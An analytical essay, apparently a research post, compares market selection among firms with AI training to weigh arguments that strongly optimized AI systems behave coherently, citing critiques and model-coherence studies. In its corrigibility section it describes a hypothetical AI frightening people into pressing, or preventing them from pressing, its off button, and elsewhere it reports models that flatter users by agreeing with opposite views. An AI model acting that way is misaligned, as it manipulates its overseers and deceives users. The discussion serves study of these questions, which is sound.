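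Another defense is that the losses are small compared with profit. This is true of football and perhaps of retail, but a 17% gain in productivity is hardly small. Even where the losses are small, this defense supports only predictions about profit. In the pricing example, the chain charges 12.5% too little in one store and about 17% too much in the other, yet it loses less than 4% of its profit. Profit changes slowly near its maximum, so a firm can earn almost as much as possible while its prices are far from optimal. Anyone who used the theory to predict the price in a particular store would be badly wrong.

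### Why firms take so long to improve

The remaining defense is that firms maximize profit eventually. Football teams largely came to follow Carter and Machol's advice, but it took them about forty years, and the theory of profit maximization includes no estimate of how long firms will take.

One reason is that a firm's own results can be too noisy to learn from. Suppose an average team plays more boldly and raises its chance of winning each game from 50% to 52.1%. Luck alone typically moves its record by about two wins in a 16-game season, while the new strategy adds about a third of a win. A coach who judged the strategy by wins and losses would need about 140 seasons before the extra wins were twice as large as the typical effect of luck. Romer could detect the mistake with three seasons of data because he combined thousands of plays from across the league and didn't rely on the results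 of games.

A coach who does find out may still prefer to kick. If he goes for it and fails, everyone can see which decision to blame, while a punt that gradually leads to a loss looks normal. Romer considered whether coaches are punished more for unconventional failures than they are rewarded for unconventional successes. That would help the habit last, but he pointed out that it doesn't explain why the convention was too cautious in the first place. The league average rose from 31% to 43% in the season after Philadelphia won the championship with unusually bold play. One championship is weak evidence that a tactic works, but it may have made the tactic easier to defend to an owner.

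Managers' incentives explain less about the Indian firms. Bloom and colleagues thought the main obstacle was a lack of information. Many firms had not heard of the practices or did not know what the practices could achieve.

Outsiders usually can't eliminate these mistakes by trading, either. A gambler who knows that coaches kick too often can't make money by betting on games, because both teams do it. An investor could buy a retail chain and change its prices, but if she has to pay $1 billion more than the market value for control, an extra $16 million a year is a poor return. Rivals may even prefer the mistake to continue. For example, when a small Texas company asks too much for its plants' power in the auction, its competitors sell more.

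Better-run firms could still drive the others out, as the theory of market selection suggests, but only if they can enter the industry and grow. A new football team can't join the league without the league's permission. Bloom and colleagues concluded that limits on entry and growth had protected badly managed firms in India. One limit was managers' time, since a well-run firm can't take its rivals' customers if it has nobody to run another plant.

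### When it doesn't pay to correct customers

Competition can also preserve customers' mistakes, even when every firm maximizes profit. In 2006 the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson published a model of shrouded attributes, which are costs that sellers hide, such as hotel minibar prices or the price of ink for a cheap printer.

Suppose a hotel room costs $100 a night to provide, and extras such as snacks cost the hotel nothing. Hotels can charge up to $30 for the extras. A careful guest foresees this and brings her own, which costs her $10 in money and trouble. A naive guest doesn't think about extras when he books and ends up paying the $30. Half of all guests are naive, and hotels can't tell which ones.

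1. Each hotel charges the full $30 for extras, because only naive guests buy them and they don't compare those prices when booking. This earns an average of $15 per guest.
2. That makes every guest worth competing for, so hotels cut their room prices until the profit is gone. A room then costs $100 − $15 = $85.
3. An honest hotel now enters. It includes the extras in the room price and advertises what other hotels charge for them. It has to charge $100 to cover its costs.

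| Guest | Room | Extras | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive guest at an ordinary hotel | $85 | $30 | $115 |
| Careful guest at an ordinary hotel | $85 | $10 | $95 |
| Any guest at the honest hotel | $100 | included | $100 |

A naive guest who never sees the advertisement picks the $85 room. One who sees it learns to be careful, and then does better at the ordinary hotel, where she pays $95 instead of the honest hotel's $100. The honest hotel therefore pays to educate its competitors' customers but wins none of them.

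The ordinary hotels don't make unusual profits from this. The naive guests' money subsidizes the careful guests, who pay $85 for a room that costs the hotel $100 to provide. Careful guests therefore have no reason to complain, although each spends $10 to avoid buying something that costs the hotel nothing to supply.

The result depends on how many guests are naive. If only one in five were, the extras would earn an average of $6 per guest and rooms would cost $94. A careful guest would then spend $104 in total at an ordinary hotel, so the honest hotel could attract her at $100. In general, an honest hotel fails if

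share of naive guests × price of extras > cost of avoiding them

With these prices, hidden charges can last if more than a third of guests are naive. Experience could push the share below a third, since a guest who has paid $30 for snacks may remember it next time. But if enough first-time guests keep arriving, the charges can continue indefinitely, even though any hotel is free to advertise the truth about them.

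## The argument that strong optimization makes AI systems look rational

Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky expect a very capable AI system to make every obvious improvement, unlike the football coaches who ignored good advice for about forty years or the badly run textile mills that stayed open. They think that whatever makes a system very capable will also remove any mistake an outsider could easily point out.

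### From taxi rides to a prediction

Omohundro made the argument about systems that redesign themselves. Yudkowsky extended it to agents that become capable in other ways, such as through training, evolution or their programmers' work. His version appears in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page on a former website about mathematics and AI alignment. It has five steps:

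1. Incoherent agents sometimes do things that leave them worse off by their own standards, such as paying for taxi rides in a circle.
2. Optimization pressure that is strong and general enough will remove such behavior when a better alternative is easy to compute.
3. If people can predict a particular incoherence, the better alternative must be easy to compute. If the incoherence is large enough for people to care about, it costs the agent enough to be worth removing.
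4. People will therefore be unable to predict any large, specific incoherence in a highly optimized agent.
5. They should therefore reason about the agent as if it were coherent.

Yudkowsky illustrates the first step with a version of the Allais choices. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Suppose someone with these preferences is about to roll two ten-sided dice for a number from 00 to 99. If a switch is set to A, she gets $1 million for a number of 90 or more. If it is set to B, she gets $5 million for a number of 91 or more.

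The switch starts at A, and she pays a cent to move it to B. If the first die comes up 9, A now gives her a certain $1 million and B a 90% chance of $5 million, so she pays another cent to move it back. If the first die shows anything else, she wins nothing at either setting. She ends up two cents poorer in the first case, and one cent poorer in the second, than if she had left the switch at A.

She could also save the money by foreseeing that she might move the switch back and leaving it alone. Her preferences would still fit no utility function, but they would no longer cost her money in this case. So removing a loss doesn't always remove the incoherence that caused it.

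The second step can happen without anyone knowing the theory. The agent or its programmers may notice that it is wasting money on taxis and correct that particular loss, or a training process may correct it by rewarding the agent less for the waste.

In the fourth step, Yudkowsky claims only that we won't be able to say in advance where an advanced agent's large lapses in coherence will occur. He accepts that perfect coherence takes more computing power than any real agent has, and he expects even advanced agents to make mistakes. For example, an agent might say that a mathematical statement is 30% likely to be true. Asked how likely it is that this statement and a second one are both true, it might say 40%, because the second statement suggests a way to prove the first. These answers are incoherent, since two statements can't be more likely to be true together than one of them is alone.

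### Where Yudkowsky thinks the argument could fail

Yudkowsky lists several ways in which an advanced agent could be incoherent after all:

- Optimization might make an agent very capable but overlook one kind of incoherence. The agent would also have to tolerate that incoherence when it improved itself.
- Some predictable incoherence may do the agent no harm, in which case it isn't worth even a little computing power to remove.
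- There are so many possible designs for a mind that some of them probably escape the argument.
- Something better than probability theory and decision theory may exist, and an agent that used it might look incoherent to us.
- People might create a powerful system by running known algorithms on a huge amount of computing power, and then prevent it from improving itself or building other agents.
- The last step might fail, so that an agent with no predictable incoherence still shouldn't be treated as coherent. Yudkowsky knew of no relevant case.

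Elsewhere he gave a 75% probability that a dangerously powerful agent would have gone through strong, general optimization. He also advised developers not to rely on the conclusion, because a safe method of building AI should not fail catastrophically if the theory is wrong.

### Prices as the model for a superhuman mind

Yudkowsky calls an agent efficient relative to an observer if it makes no error that the observer could predict. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* applies this definition to beliefs and plans.

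An agent's beliefs are efficient relative to us if we can't tell in which direction its estimates will be wrong. A superintelligent system may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But we shouldn't expect it to guess 10% too high, because it could follow whatever reasoning led us to expect this and lower its guess. A commenter gave a short proof of this idea. Suppose a superintelligence corrects any bias it knows about and predicts its own errors better than humans can. If humans could predict one of its errors, it could too, and would already have corrected it.

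The proof supports its conclusion only if its assumptions hold. People can easily correct a biased estimate by changing a number, but they can find a habit hard to correct even when they know about it.

An agent's plans are efficient relative to us if we can't think of a plan that would serve its goals better. Suppose someone argues that a machine built to make paperclips would follow plan X, and we notice that plan Y would produce more paperclips. We should conclude that the machine won't choose X, unless we have underestimated X or overestimated Y.

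Yudkowsky's main model for beliefs is the short-term price of a heavily traded asset. Share prices are sometimes badly wrong and then fall sharply, but he thinks nobody can reliably predict 10% changes in the prices of large American companies a month ahead. His closest example for plans is a modern chess program. An ordinary player who sees it make a move that looks like a blunder should assume she has misunderstood the position.

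Yudkowsky denies that economic theory implies companies always find the best plan. If it did, we could get the best nuclear power plant anyone could imagine just by writing a company a good enough contract. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive, because traders had known for years that keeping the executive was a mistake but had no way to profit by correcting it.

The evidence about badly run firms therefore doesn't weaken Yudkowsky's argument, but economics also gives it less support. Prices are estimates, and a market doesn't choose between plans. As he notes, nobody knows how to get a market to design a reactor by spending $100 million on it. So economics offers a model for an AI system's beliefs but not for its actions, which people worry about more.

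The comparison has limits even for beliefs. A price becomes accurate because many people try to profit from its errors, but a single AI system has no crowd correcting it. Even a crowd can fail to correct a price, as it did with Palm's shares. If we can't tell which way a price or an agent will err, our best single guess is that it won't err, but that guess may still be far from the truth.

Another commenter on the page objected that the problem of controlling AI doesn't suddenly change when a system becomes better than humans at everything, and that a system better than us at only some things could be just as dangerous. Yudkowsky agreed that people often assume more efficiency than their conclusions need, but replied that a system with no efficiency in any domain couldn't play chess at a superhuman level, and so wouldn't matter.

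### Whether every behavior maximizes something

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objected in 2018 that the conclusion is consistent with any behavior. For example, we can describe a robot that lies on the floor and twitches with a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history in which it makes those twitches and 0 to every other history. By this measure, the robot is a perfect maximizer even though it is no danger to anyone.

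Richard Ngo examined whether a better definition of coherence would answer the objection. Under one definition, an agent has preferences only about the state of the world at a given moment, which does make the traveller who pays to go round in a circle look incoherent. But this definition also excludes reasonable goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. No one could tell from the state of the world at a single moment whether the writer had succeeded.

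The definition also fails in practice, because the traveller never returns to exactly the same state. She comes home older and remembers the trip. If these differences count, she never chose between the same options twice.

If we let an agent care about whole histories, the book becomes a legitimate goal, but so do the twitches and the circular taxi rides. If the agent also has limited information, we can explain almost any action by supposing that it had strange enough beliefs. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor predictor of real behavior, and that it would be better to ask how far a system pursues goals in the ordinary sense.

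Wei Dai tried to defend the argument by proposing that two histories count as the same outcome if no optimization process in our world is likely to favor one over the other. Nobody trains or selects robots for one exact sequence of twitches over another, so all such sequences count as the same outcome, and no utility function can single out the one the robot performed. Differences in money, computing time and completed tasks still count, because developers and competitors care about them.

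Dai's proposal gives the claim about AI some content, much as economists give content to claims about shoppers by counting an apple as the same good in both weeks. But Shah pointed out that the claim about AI then depends on what developers and other optimizers want. Someone who already knows what they want can predict an AI system's goals directly, and may not need coherence.

### A push towards coherence

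Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answered Shah differently. She agreed that any behavior could be coherent in principle, but argued that this matters little if coherence makes some behaviors much more likely than others.

She also thought that Shah was judging agents only from the outside. Imagine two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from the outside, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off. Likewise, an agent whose preferences conflict with each other may have a reason to change, even if somebody could invent a utility function under which its current behavior is rational.

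In another of her examples, an AI assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally takes $1 off in exchange for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6, which is $1 more than at first, and can't go to the morning classes. The assistant might have wanted this exact series of deals. But if it just prefers better memberships and lower prices, and weighs them differently each time it compares two deals, it is wasting money by its own standards. The assistant, its makers and its owner then all have a reason to fix the inconsistency.

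Grace expects such repairs to leave an agent's goals roughly as they were. An agent that trades anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a fixed rate, such as 12, rather than develop a strong preference for one particular sequence of trades. It will also waste less, and so pursue red balls more effectively. She compares the incoherent agent to a company with three chief executives who take turns and keep undoing one another's work.

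This argument is a reason to expect a tendency, but Grace doesn't claim to know how strong it is. Humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years. If a system has nothing like preferences, the argument may not apply to it directly, though its makers' preferences could create a similar pressure. Her answer to Shah seems right, but a pressure of unknown strength can't support Yudkowsky's claim that people won't be able to find any large incoherence.

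### Agents that have no preference either way

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the first step of Yudkowsky's argument. People who hold that incoherent agents must lose something often cite theorems as support, so Thornley checked what each one proves. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses. The Dutch book results do, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which is about which decision rules avoid needless losses, assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley also says that Omohundro overlooked completeness in his proof.

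An agent violates completeness when it neither prefers one of two options nor likes them equally. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the album's owner liked them equally, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still prefers neither after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

Suppose she starts with the egg and a dollar. A dealer offers her the album for both, then offers her only the egg back for the album. She has nothing against either swap, so she might accept both and end up a dollar poorer.

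Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. She gave up the egg with a dollar, so she won't accept the egg alone, and she keeps the album. The policy protects her from every money pump of this kind. It never makes her act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades and plan ahead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a more formal version by Petersen (2023).

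Tests of rationality can miss a gap in someone's preferences. A person forced to choose between the egg and the album will pick one, and may pick the other next time. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), such forced choices can make a fully rational agent look only partly rational. Developers usually collect data on human preferences this way too, without letting people say that two options can't be compared.

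Shah replied to Thornley with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every move between situations, and nobody can use it as a money pump. If it would pay to move from one situation to a second, and from the second to a third, then it would have to be paid to return to the first. Thornley accepted the proof but said that it only rules out circular preferences. As Shah had acknowledged, an agent with a price for every move already has complete preferences. They agreed on most of the substance, and Shah thought that nobody could argue for AI risk from coherence alone. He thought one would also have to show that AI systems will have goals, and that this could be shown on other grounds.

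Another commenter objected that the title was wrong because the theorems are real. He thought critics needed a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of showing that incoherent agents lose out.

Thornley's policy is a good answer to the money pump, but it only prevents losses. An agent with preferential gaps can still pass up gains, as the market for peppers and mushrooms did. Optimization might therefore close some gaps if it penalizes missed gains as well as losses.

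### Whether coherence is worth what it costs

The philosopher Adam Bales argued in 2023 that even a very capable AI system might not avoid every money pump. He noted that nobody has a money-pump argument for the continuity axiom. Someone who violates it may pay a penny to avoid even the smallest chance of a terrible outcome, which is odd but doesn't guarantee a loss.

His evidence against the second step includes company boards. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If they decide by majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, even though each member's own preferences may be consistent. Companies compete hard and still use majority voting, presumably because such cycles rarely do much harm or because voting has other advantages.

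Bales thinks that an AI system would gain less from coherence than people assume. It loses nothing from a money pump that nobody runs, and a perfectly coherent system can still fall for false information or give in to threats. Making a system coherent also takes effort that developers could use to improve it in other ways, and working out the best choice in every possible situation takes an impossible amount of computing power.

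A system that designs its own successor may have another reason to leave its preferences unchanged. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To make its successor consistent, it has to change one of these preferences. If it makes the successor prefer A to C, the successor will pay to get A instead of C. The original system prefers C to A, so by its standards the successor is paying for a worse outcome.

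These points are strong objections to a prediction of perfect coherence but weaker ones to Yudkowsky's version, which covers only incoherence that humans can foresee and that is easy to remove. It takes little computing power to notice a $150 loss on taxis. Bales himself suggests a weaker prediction, that optimization will make AI systems behave more like ideal agents, especially in situations they are likely to encounter. He adds that we still can't use the theory to predict much about what a system will do unless we know something about its goals.

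### The Apollo program as evidence

In September 2021 Ngo asked Yudkowsky how far the predictive successes of economics supported expected utility theory. Yudkowsky replied that the Apollo program was much deeper evidence, because humans had reached the moon with minds that evolved for getting around the savanna. He thought people who linked utility to economics had far too narrow an idea of it. To him, utility meant that minds want some things more than others, expect some things more than others, and combine the two when they decide what to do. He believed this structure still worked on problems so different from those of the savanna because it is simple.

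Ngo asked for successful predictions from expected utility theory. He argued that people easily convince themselves that an elegant theory fits what they already know, and that new predictions are the best protection against this. He expected a deep theory to turn out useful in unexpected places, as evolution has. A good record of predictions would show that expected utility theory describes real agents in general. Without one, he thought, applying it to AI might be no more than a suggestive comparison, like applying the theory of fluids to the economy because money flows.

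Yudkowsky thought that such a record was too much to ask of so simple an idea, because people have usually already made the same predictions on shallower grounds. Evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex, which impresses nobody because everyone already knew it. Similarly, he said, the idea of utility predicts that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, she will look for another. When Ngo counted uses of the central limit theorem as successes for probability theory, Yudkowsky replied that by that standard he could count every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success for his idea, but that this would prove little about AI.

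Yudkowsky thought Ngo should have asked how we know that AI systems will resemble the theory, rather than whether the theory is powerful. He admitted that he would have loved detailed, confirmed predictions, and said he was less certain than he would be about a law of thermodynamics.

The moon landings show that abilities shaped in one environment can work in a very different one. But they are weak evidence for coherence, because humans achieved them and humans also make the Allais choices. Yudkowsky's loose description of utility also fits prospect theory, in which people weigh outcomes by how much they want them and how likely they seem. If the evidence fits both expected utility theory and prospect theory, we can't use it to predict which one AI systems will follow.

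John Wentworth offered an example closer to what Ngo wanted. Many bacteria can turn one chemical into another and back, which is useful because their surroundings change. Utility theory predicts that a bacterium won't waste energy by running both reactions at once. For many reactions together, it predicts that we can give each chemical a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. The reactions could fail this test, just as a shopper's purchases could.

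Wentworth had not seen data on whether cells pass. He expected most exceptions to lead biologists to a useful function they had missed, such as keeping a chemical at a steady level. Another participant worried that the theory could then survive any result. Wentworth answered that if biologists examined an exception and found no such function, the exception would count heavily against the theory.

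### "Name three"

The dispute resumed in September 2025, when Raemon (2025) published *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* on the forum LessWrong. An AI system is corrigible if it lets its developers correct it or switch it off. The post reprints supplementary material for a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both work, had tried for years without success to describe a corrigible agent that maximizes expected utility.

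Suppose an AI system expects a utility of 10 from carrying on with its task. Its designers set the utility of shutting down to 10 as well, so that it has no incentive to cause or prevent a shutdown. If something then goes wrong with the task and carrying on is worth only 6, shutting down has the higher utility, and the system may try to frighten people into pressing the off button. If the task had gone better than expected, the system would have tried to stop them from pressing it.

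Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, replied that the assumption of expected utility itself made the problem so hard. He argued that its axioms don't describe people, states, companies or language models well. He also asked why animals are so unlike the agents in the theory if evolution optimizes agents so strongly, and answered that this is partly because the theory ignores the resources that computation uses. Other commenters mentioned Thornley's proposal to give AI systems incomplete preferences, though one warned that only some decision rules for such systems would allow people to shut them down.

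One defender called expected utility theory the best theory of rational agents we have. He thought rejecting its conclusions because of its flaws would be like rejecting Newton's theory of gravity because it isn't perfect. When someone claimed that expected utility theory had made plenty of accurate predictions in game theory and microeconomics, another commenter challenged them to name three.

The best-known predictions of rational-choice economics don't require agents to be coherent. Becker's shoppers, who choose at random, still buy less tea when its price rises, and a market can be hard to beat as long as some traders look for easy profits. Expected utility theory predicts fairly well which of two gambles most people will choose, but rival theories do slightly better.

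The theory's defenders thought a good record in economics would be a reason to take its alarming conclusion about AI seriously, even though the theory sometimes fails. The critics wanted the failures counted too. One said that people should rely on the theory only if it has predicted well, not because they have nothing better. Another pointed out that Newton's theory is extremely accurate in almost every everyday situation, and that physicists know where it stops working. Nobody has a comparable rule for where expected utility theory stops working, just as Friedman had none for his hypothesis about leaves.

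## AI training compared with selection among firms and traders

Economists can list the conditions under which competition removes mistakes, so we can check whether AI training meets them. Results have to come in often enough to learn from. Everyone has to compete on a single score, such as profit, and those who do badly on it have to lose resources. Whatever led to success has to carry over into the next round, as Nelson and Winter required of firms' decision rules. Situations that would expose a mistake also have to come up. In an incomplete market, a trader can keep a false belief because nobody offers her the bet that would expose it.

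Three pressures act on an AI system, and each rewards something different. Pretraining rewards accurate predictions of text, reinforcement learning rewards good performance on whatever the designers choose to grade, and competition between AI companies rewards whatever customers will pay for.

| Condition | Firms and traders | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Competition between AI companies |
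|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent feedback | Immediate for a bet, slow for a company's strategy | After every word | After an answer or a whole task | Over months of sales |
| A single score | Profit or wealth | Probability given to the next word | A grade that the designers define | Profit |
| Losses for the less successful | They lose money and may close | None, but the parameters change | None, but the parameters change | They lose customers and funding |
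| Heritable routines | Hard to copy | The parameters carry over to the next step | The parameters carry over to the next step | Models copy exactly, companies don't |
| Coverage of situations | Events that happen and that people can bet on | Whatever people have written about | Tasks that the designers include | Uses where customers notice a failure |

### Credit and blame

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the writer Gwern imagines running a business where the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Its managers make millions of decisions over many years, so if it fails, they can't tell whether to blame the accountant, the research budget or the city they chose for the head office. Selection among many companies can still favor better decisions, but it is slow and expensive.

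Training can identify what caused a good or bad result much more precisely than selection among firms can, because a computer can calculate how each parameter affected the score. Pretraining does this for every word. Reinforcement learning usually gets less feedback. Gwern describes a program that learns the video game Pong by playing 100 games of about 200 moves each. If it wins 12 of them, training makes all 2,400 moves from those games more likely and all 17,600 moves from the lost games less likely, so it discourages many good moves because of a later mistake. Over thousands of games this averages out, since good moves turn up slightly more often in the games it wins. This kind of method is crude, but it needs a third to a tenth as much practice as one that compares only the final scores of whole networks, which is roughly how bankruptcy selects among companies.

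A football coach plays too few games to learn from his own record that he kicks too often, but a program can play thousands of games in a few days. A program has the same problem as the coach, however, when a task is long and expensive to repeat. If a model spends a day on a piece of software and gets one grade at the end, it is hard to tell from that grade which of its decisions were good.

### One system instead of many traders

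The score in pretraining is closely related to the wealth of the traders who bet on a coin in Blume and Easley's model. A language model's score on each word is the logarithm of the probability it gave to that word coming next. If we score two equally patient traders the same way, the difference between their scores is the change in the logarithm of their wealth ratio. So if two language models bet against each other on every next word as these traders do, the one with the better pretraining score would end up with most of the money.

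Training removes this kind of error better than the market does in several ways. A mistaken trader could still take over the market by saving more than his rival, but a network has no savings to make up for bad predictions. The market price could settle only at a probability that some trader already believed, while training can move a model to the right probability even if no model started there. Like the market, training needs plenty of evidence to remove a small error, but thirty years of daily coin tosses would be a tiny part of the text in a pretraining run.

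Training has all these advantages because it edits one system, whereas a market moves money between many. Alchian noticed that firms learning by trial and error can get stuck below the maximum, and editing has the same drawback. Training moves in small steps that each improve the score, so a habit may be hard to remove if removing it would also weaken useful abilities.

Developers sometimes do select among many systems. Gwern gives the example of 30 agents that learned to play capture the flag. Each learned from the points it earned within a match. After each set of matches, the researchers' program replaced the agents that won least with altered copies of better ones. Companies can't copy themselves like this, which Gwern thinks is why the best-run company of fifty years ago hasn't taken over every industry. A new division may not inherit what made its parent successful, and India's well-run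 textile firms couldn't expand without more managers. An AI company can run as many identical copies of its best model as its computers can handle.

Copying a model exactly reproduces its mistakes as well as its skills, so the mistakes of ten thousand copies don't cancel out as the random choices of Becker's shoppers did.

### Who sets the score

Designers choose what reinforcement learning rewards, whereas a company can't choose what counts as profit. This difference matters in Gwern's account of markets, which describes fast learning inside a system and slower learning that checks it from outside. The capture-the-flag agents learned quickly from points, but an agent could score many points and still lose the match for its team. Slower selection on wins corrected agents that had learned to chase points. Similarly, a company may judge its staff by daily users, but if those users don't bring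 in money, falling profits will eventually force it to change.

On this account, the reward in reinforcement learning is like a company's internal measure, and competition for customers is the slow outside check. That check works only for faults that drive customers away. Customers will notice if a model writes programs that crash, but they are unlikely to notice if it tells someone else the opposite of what it told them.

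Users may even prefer the inconsistent model. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models changed their answers when a user pressed them or volunteered an opinion. Suppose one user thinks a share is underpriced, another thinks it is overpriced, and a model agrees with both. If both users rate the answer highly and renew their subscriptions, reinforcement learning and the market both reward the model for contradicting itself. The AI company has no more reason to correct this than the hotels in Gabaix and Laibson's model have to warn guests about minibar prices.

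Designers can also choose a model's preferences, whereas a market doesn't choose a trader's. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) trained a small open model from Meta to have each of two attitudes to risk, one close to indifference and the other more cautious. After training, the model's choices between investments closely matched the target attitude. Expected utility theory allows either attitude, so the designers' target would have been more useful than the theory for predicting these choices.

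### Questions that nobody scores together

Training can produce inconsistent preferences even when it works perfectly. Recall the company board that prefers plan X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X because its three members vote on each pair. Suppose developers train a model on these votes and reward it whenever it picks the winner:

| Question | Rewarded answer |
|---|---|
| X or Y? | X |
| Y or Z? | Y |
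| Z or X? | Z |

A model must have circular preferences among the three plans to get full marks. The training would penalize those preferences only if it also included a task where the model lost money by trading one plan for another until it was back at the plan it started with.

Beliefs are different, because the facts link questions even when nobody scores the answers together. If training makes two probabilities accurate, it also makes them consistent with each other. *Latent Coherence* (Potash 2026) tested how consistent the probabilities given by seven recent models are. Each model got some records, such as a news source's past accuracy, and answered related questions in separate conversations. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the source is careful, a 90% chance that a report is true if the source is careful, and a 50% chance that it is true if the source is careless. To be consistent,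 the model should answer 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74% when asked directly how likely the report is to be true.

On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by 1.5 percentage points from the answers its other probabilities implied, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9. As far as Potash knew, nobody had trained either model for this kind of consistency. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. All the models did well when the records stated every number and the models only had to calculate. The inconsistencies appeared mostly when a model had to turn words such as "usually" into numbers or combine several uncertain claims.

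Within every model, the more inconsistent answers tended to be less accurate, partly because two contradictory probabilities can't both be right. More reasoning didn't seem to improve consistency. The most consistent models wrote about 400–500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per answer, while three less consistent ones wrote 4,400–7,200. Designers could penalize contradictions directly, as the research organization LawZero proposes to do in a system it calls Scientist AI.

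Models that are each consistent can still be inconsistent with one another. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) describes a test that divided linked questions from the betting site Polymarket among four leading models. The combined probabilities were inconsistent in 97.8% of cases. The average inconsistency was 39% smaller than with a weaker set of models, so general improvement had helped, but nothing in the models' training had required them to agree with one another.

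Graham and colleagues provide more evidence that coverage matters. They asked models 175 short questions that were either serious or had clear answers, such as what to do in a medical emergency. They chose these questions so that ambiguous wording or a lack of preference would be unlikely to explain contradictory answers. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another model sorted its answers into groups that contradicted each other.

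When asked the same question 20 times, models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely contradicted themselves, and all 20 answers were compatible on 71–94% of the questions. Models given extra training on one narrow task contradicted themselves much more often. One that was trained to write code with hidden security flaws gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times to describe itself, while the model it was made from always gave the same one. The extra training scored only the code, so it did nothing to keep the model's other answers consistent.

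Graham and colleagues mixed ordinary material into the training data of models that had learned to give politically slanted answers about economics, and the models' consistency returned to normal. They ran only a few such trials. The two least consistent models had also lost 16 and 20 points on a mathematics test, so the narrow training may have damaged them more generally.

### Which training removes which errors

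If training works like this, models should first lose the errors that lower their scores and keep the ones that don't. Three studies of economic choices let us check this prediction, though none was designed to test it.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 language models with 360 people and with an imaginary agent that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff. The models formed two groups, reasoning and conversational. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, behaved much like the payoff maximizer. The correlation with its choices was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models and below 0.5 for the leading conversational models. Conversational models also changed their choices more when the researchers swapped the order of the gambles or described gains as losses.

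Training in mathematical reasoning seems to explain the difference. Ge and colleagues compared open models from the same families with and without this training, and the models that had it consistently chose more like the payoff maximizer. The training rewards correct calculations, and calculating an average payoff is simple arithmetic, so developers didn't need to reward the models for rational choices between gambles.

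It is less clear which training step was responsible. Developers usually have a model imitate worked solutions before they begin reinforcement learning. When Ge and colleagues tested versions of the models saved during training, they saw no systematic effect of reinforcement learning, and they suspect that the imitation step made most of the difference. If so, reward mattered less than the comparison with profits would suggest, and the models became more rational mainly by copying good methods, which they can do only if the worked solutions contain them.

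The improvement also depended on how the researchers presented the gambles. In one version they stated the odds, and in another they listed 20 or 100 past results from which the model had to work out the odds. Every model moved away from maximizing payoffs when it saw only past results. The change was mostly moderate for the leading reasoning models but large for nearly all the smaller open models. The skill of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model trained in mathematics, was limited to problems that looked like mathematics. It chose almost perfectly predictably when it saw the odds and much more erratically when it saw past results.

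Ge and colleagues built all their tests from three pairs of gambles, so the exact correlations may not hold for other choices. Their standard, maximizing the expected payoff, is also stricter than rationality, because someone who dislikes risk can obey every axiom of rational choice and still turn down gambles that a payoff maximizer would take. People's choices correlated at only 0.14 with the payoff maximizer's, probably because the researchers chose gambles on which people tend not to maximize the payoff.

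Results for an earlier generation of models were more mixed. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put classic psychology questions to models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5. Some questions were about beliefs, where statistics gives a right answer, and others were about preferences. One preference question has two versions. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, she receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer a choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the certain amount in the first and gamble in the second.

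Newer and larger models did better on beliefs and became more like people on preferences:

| Questions | Older model | Newer small model | Newer large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs: rational answers out of 10 (Gemini) | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Preferences: human-like, irrational answers out of 6 (Claude) | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Bini and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that larger models learn statistical facts better from their training data and that training on human ratings makes models' preferences more human. Both explanations would fit the idea that a model improves at whatever its score measures. A wrong belief about probability makes predictions worse, but a human rater may well like an answer that treats a loss as she would herself.

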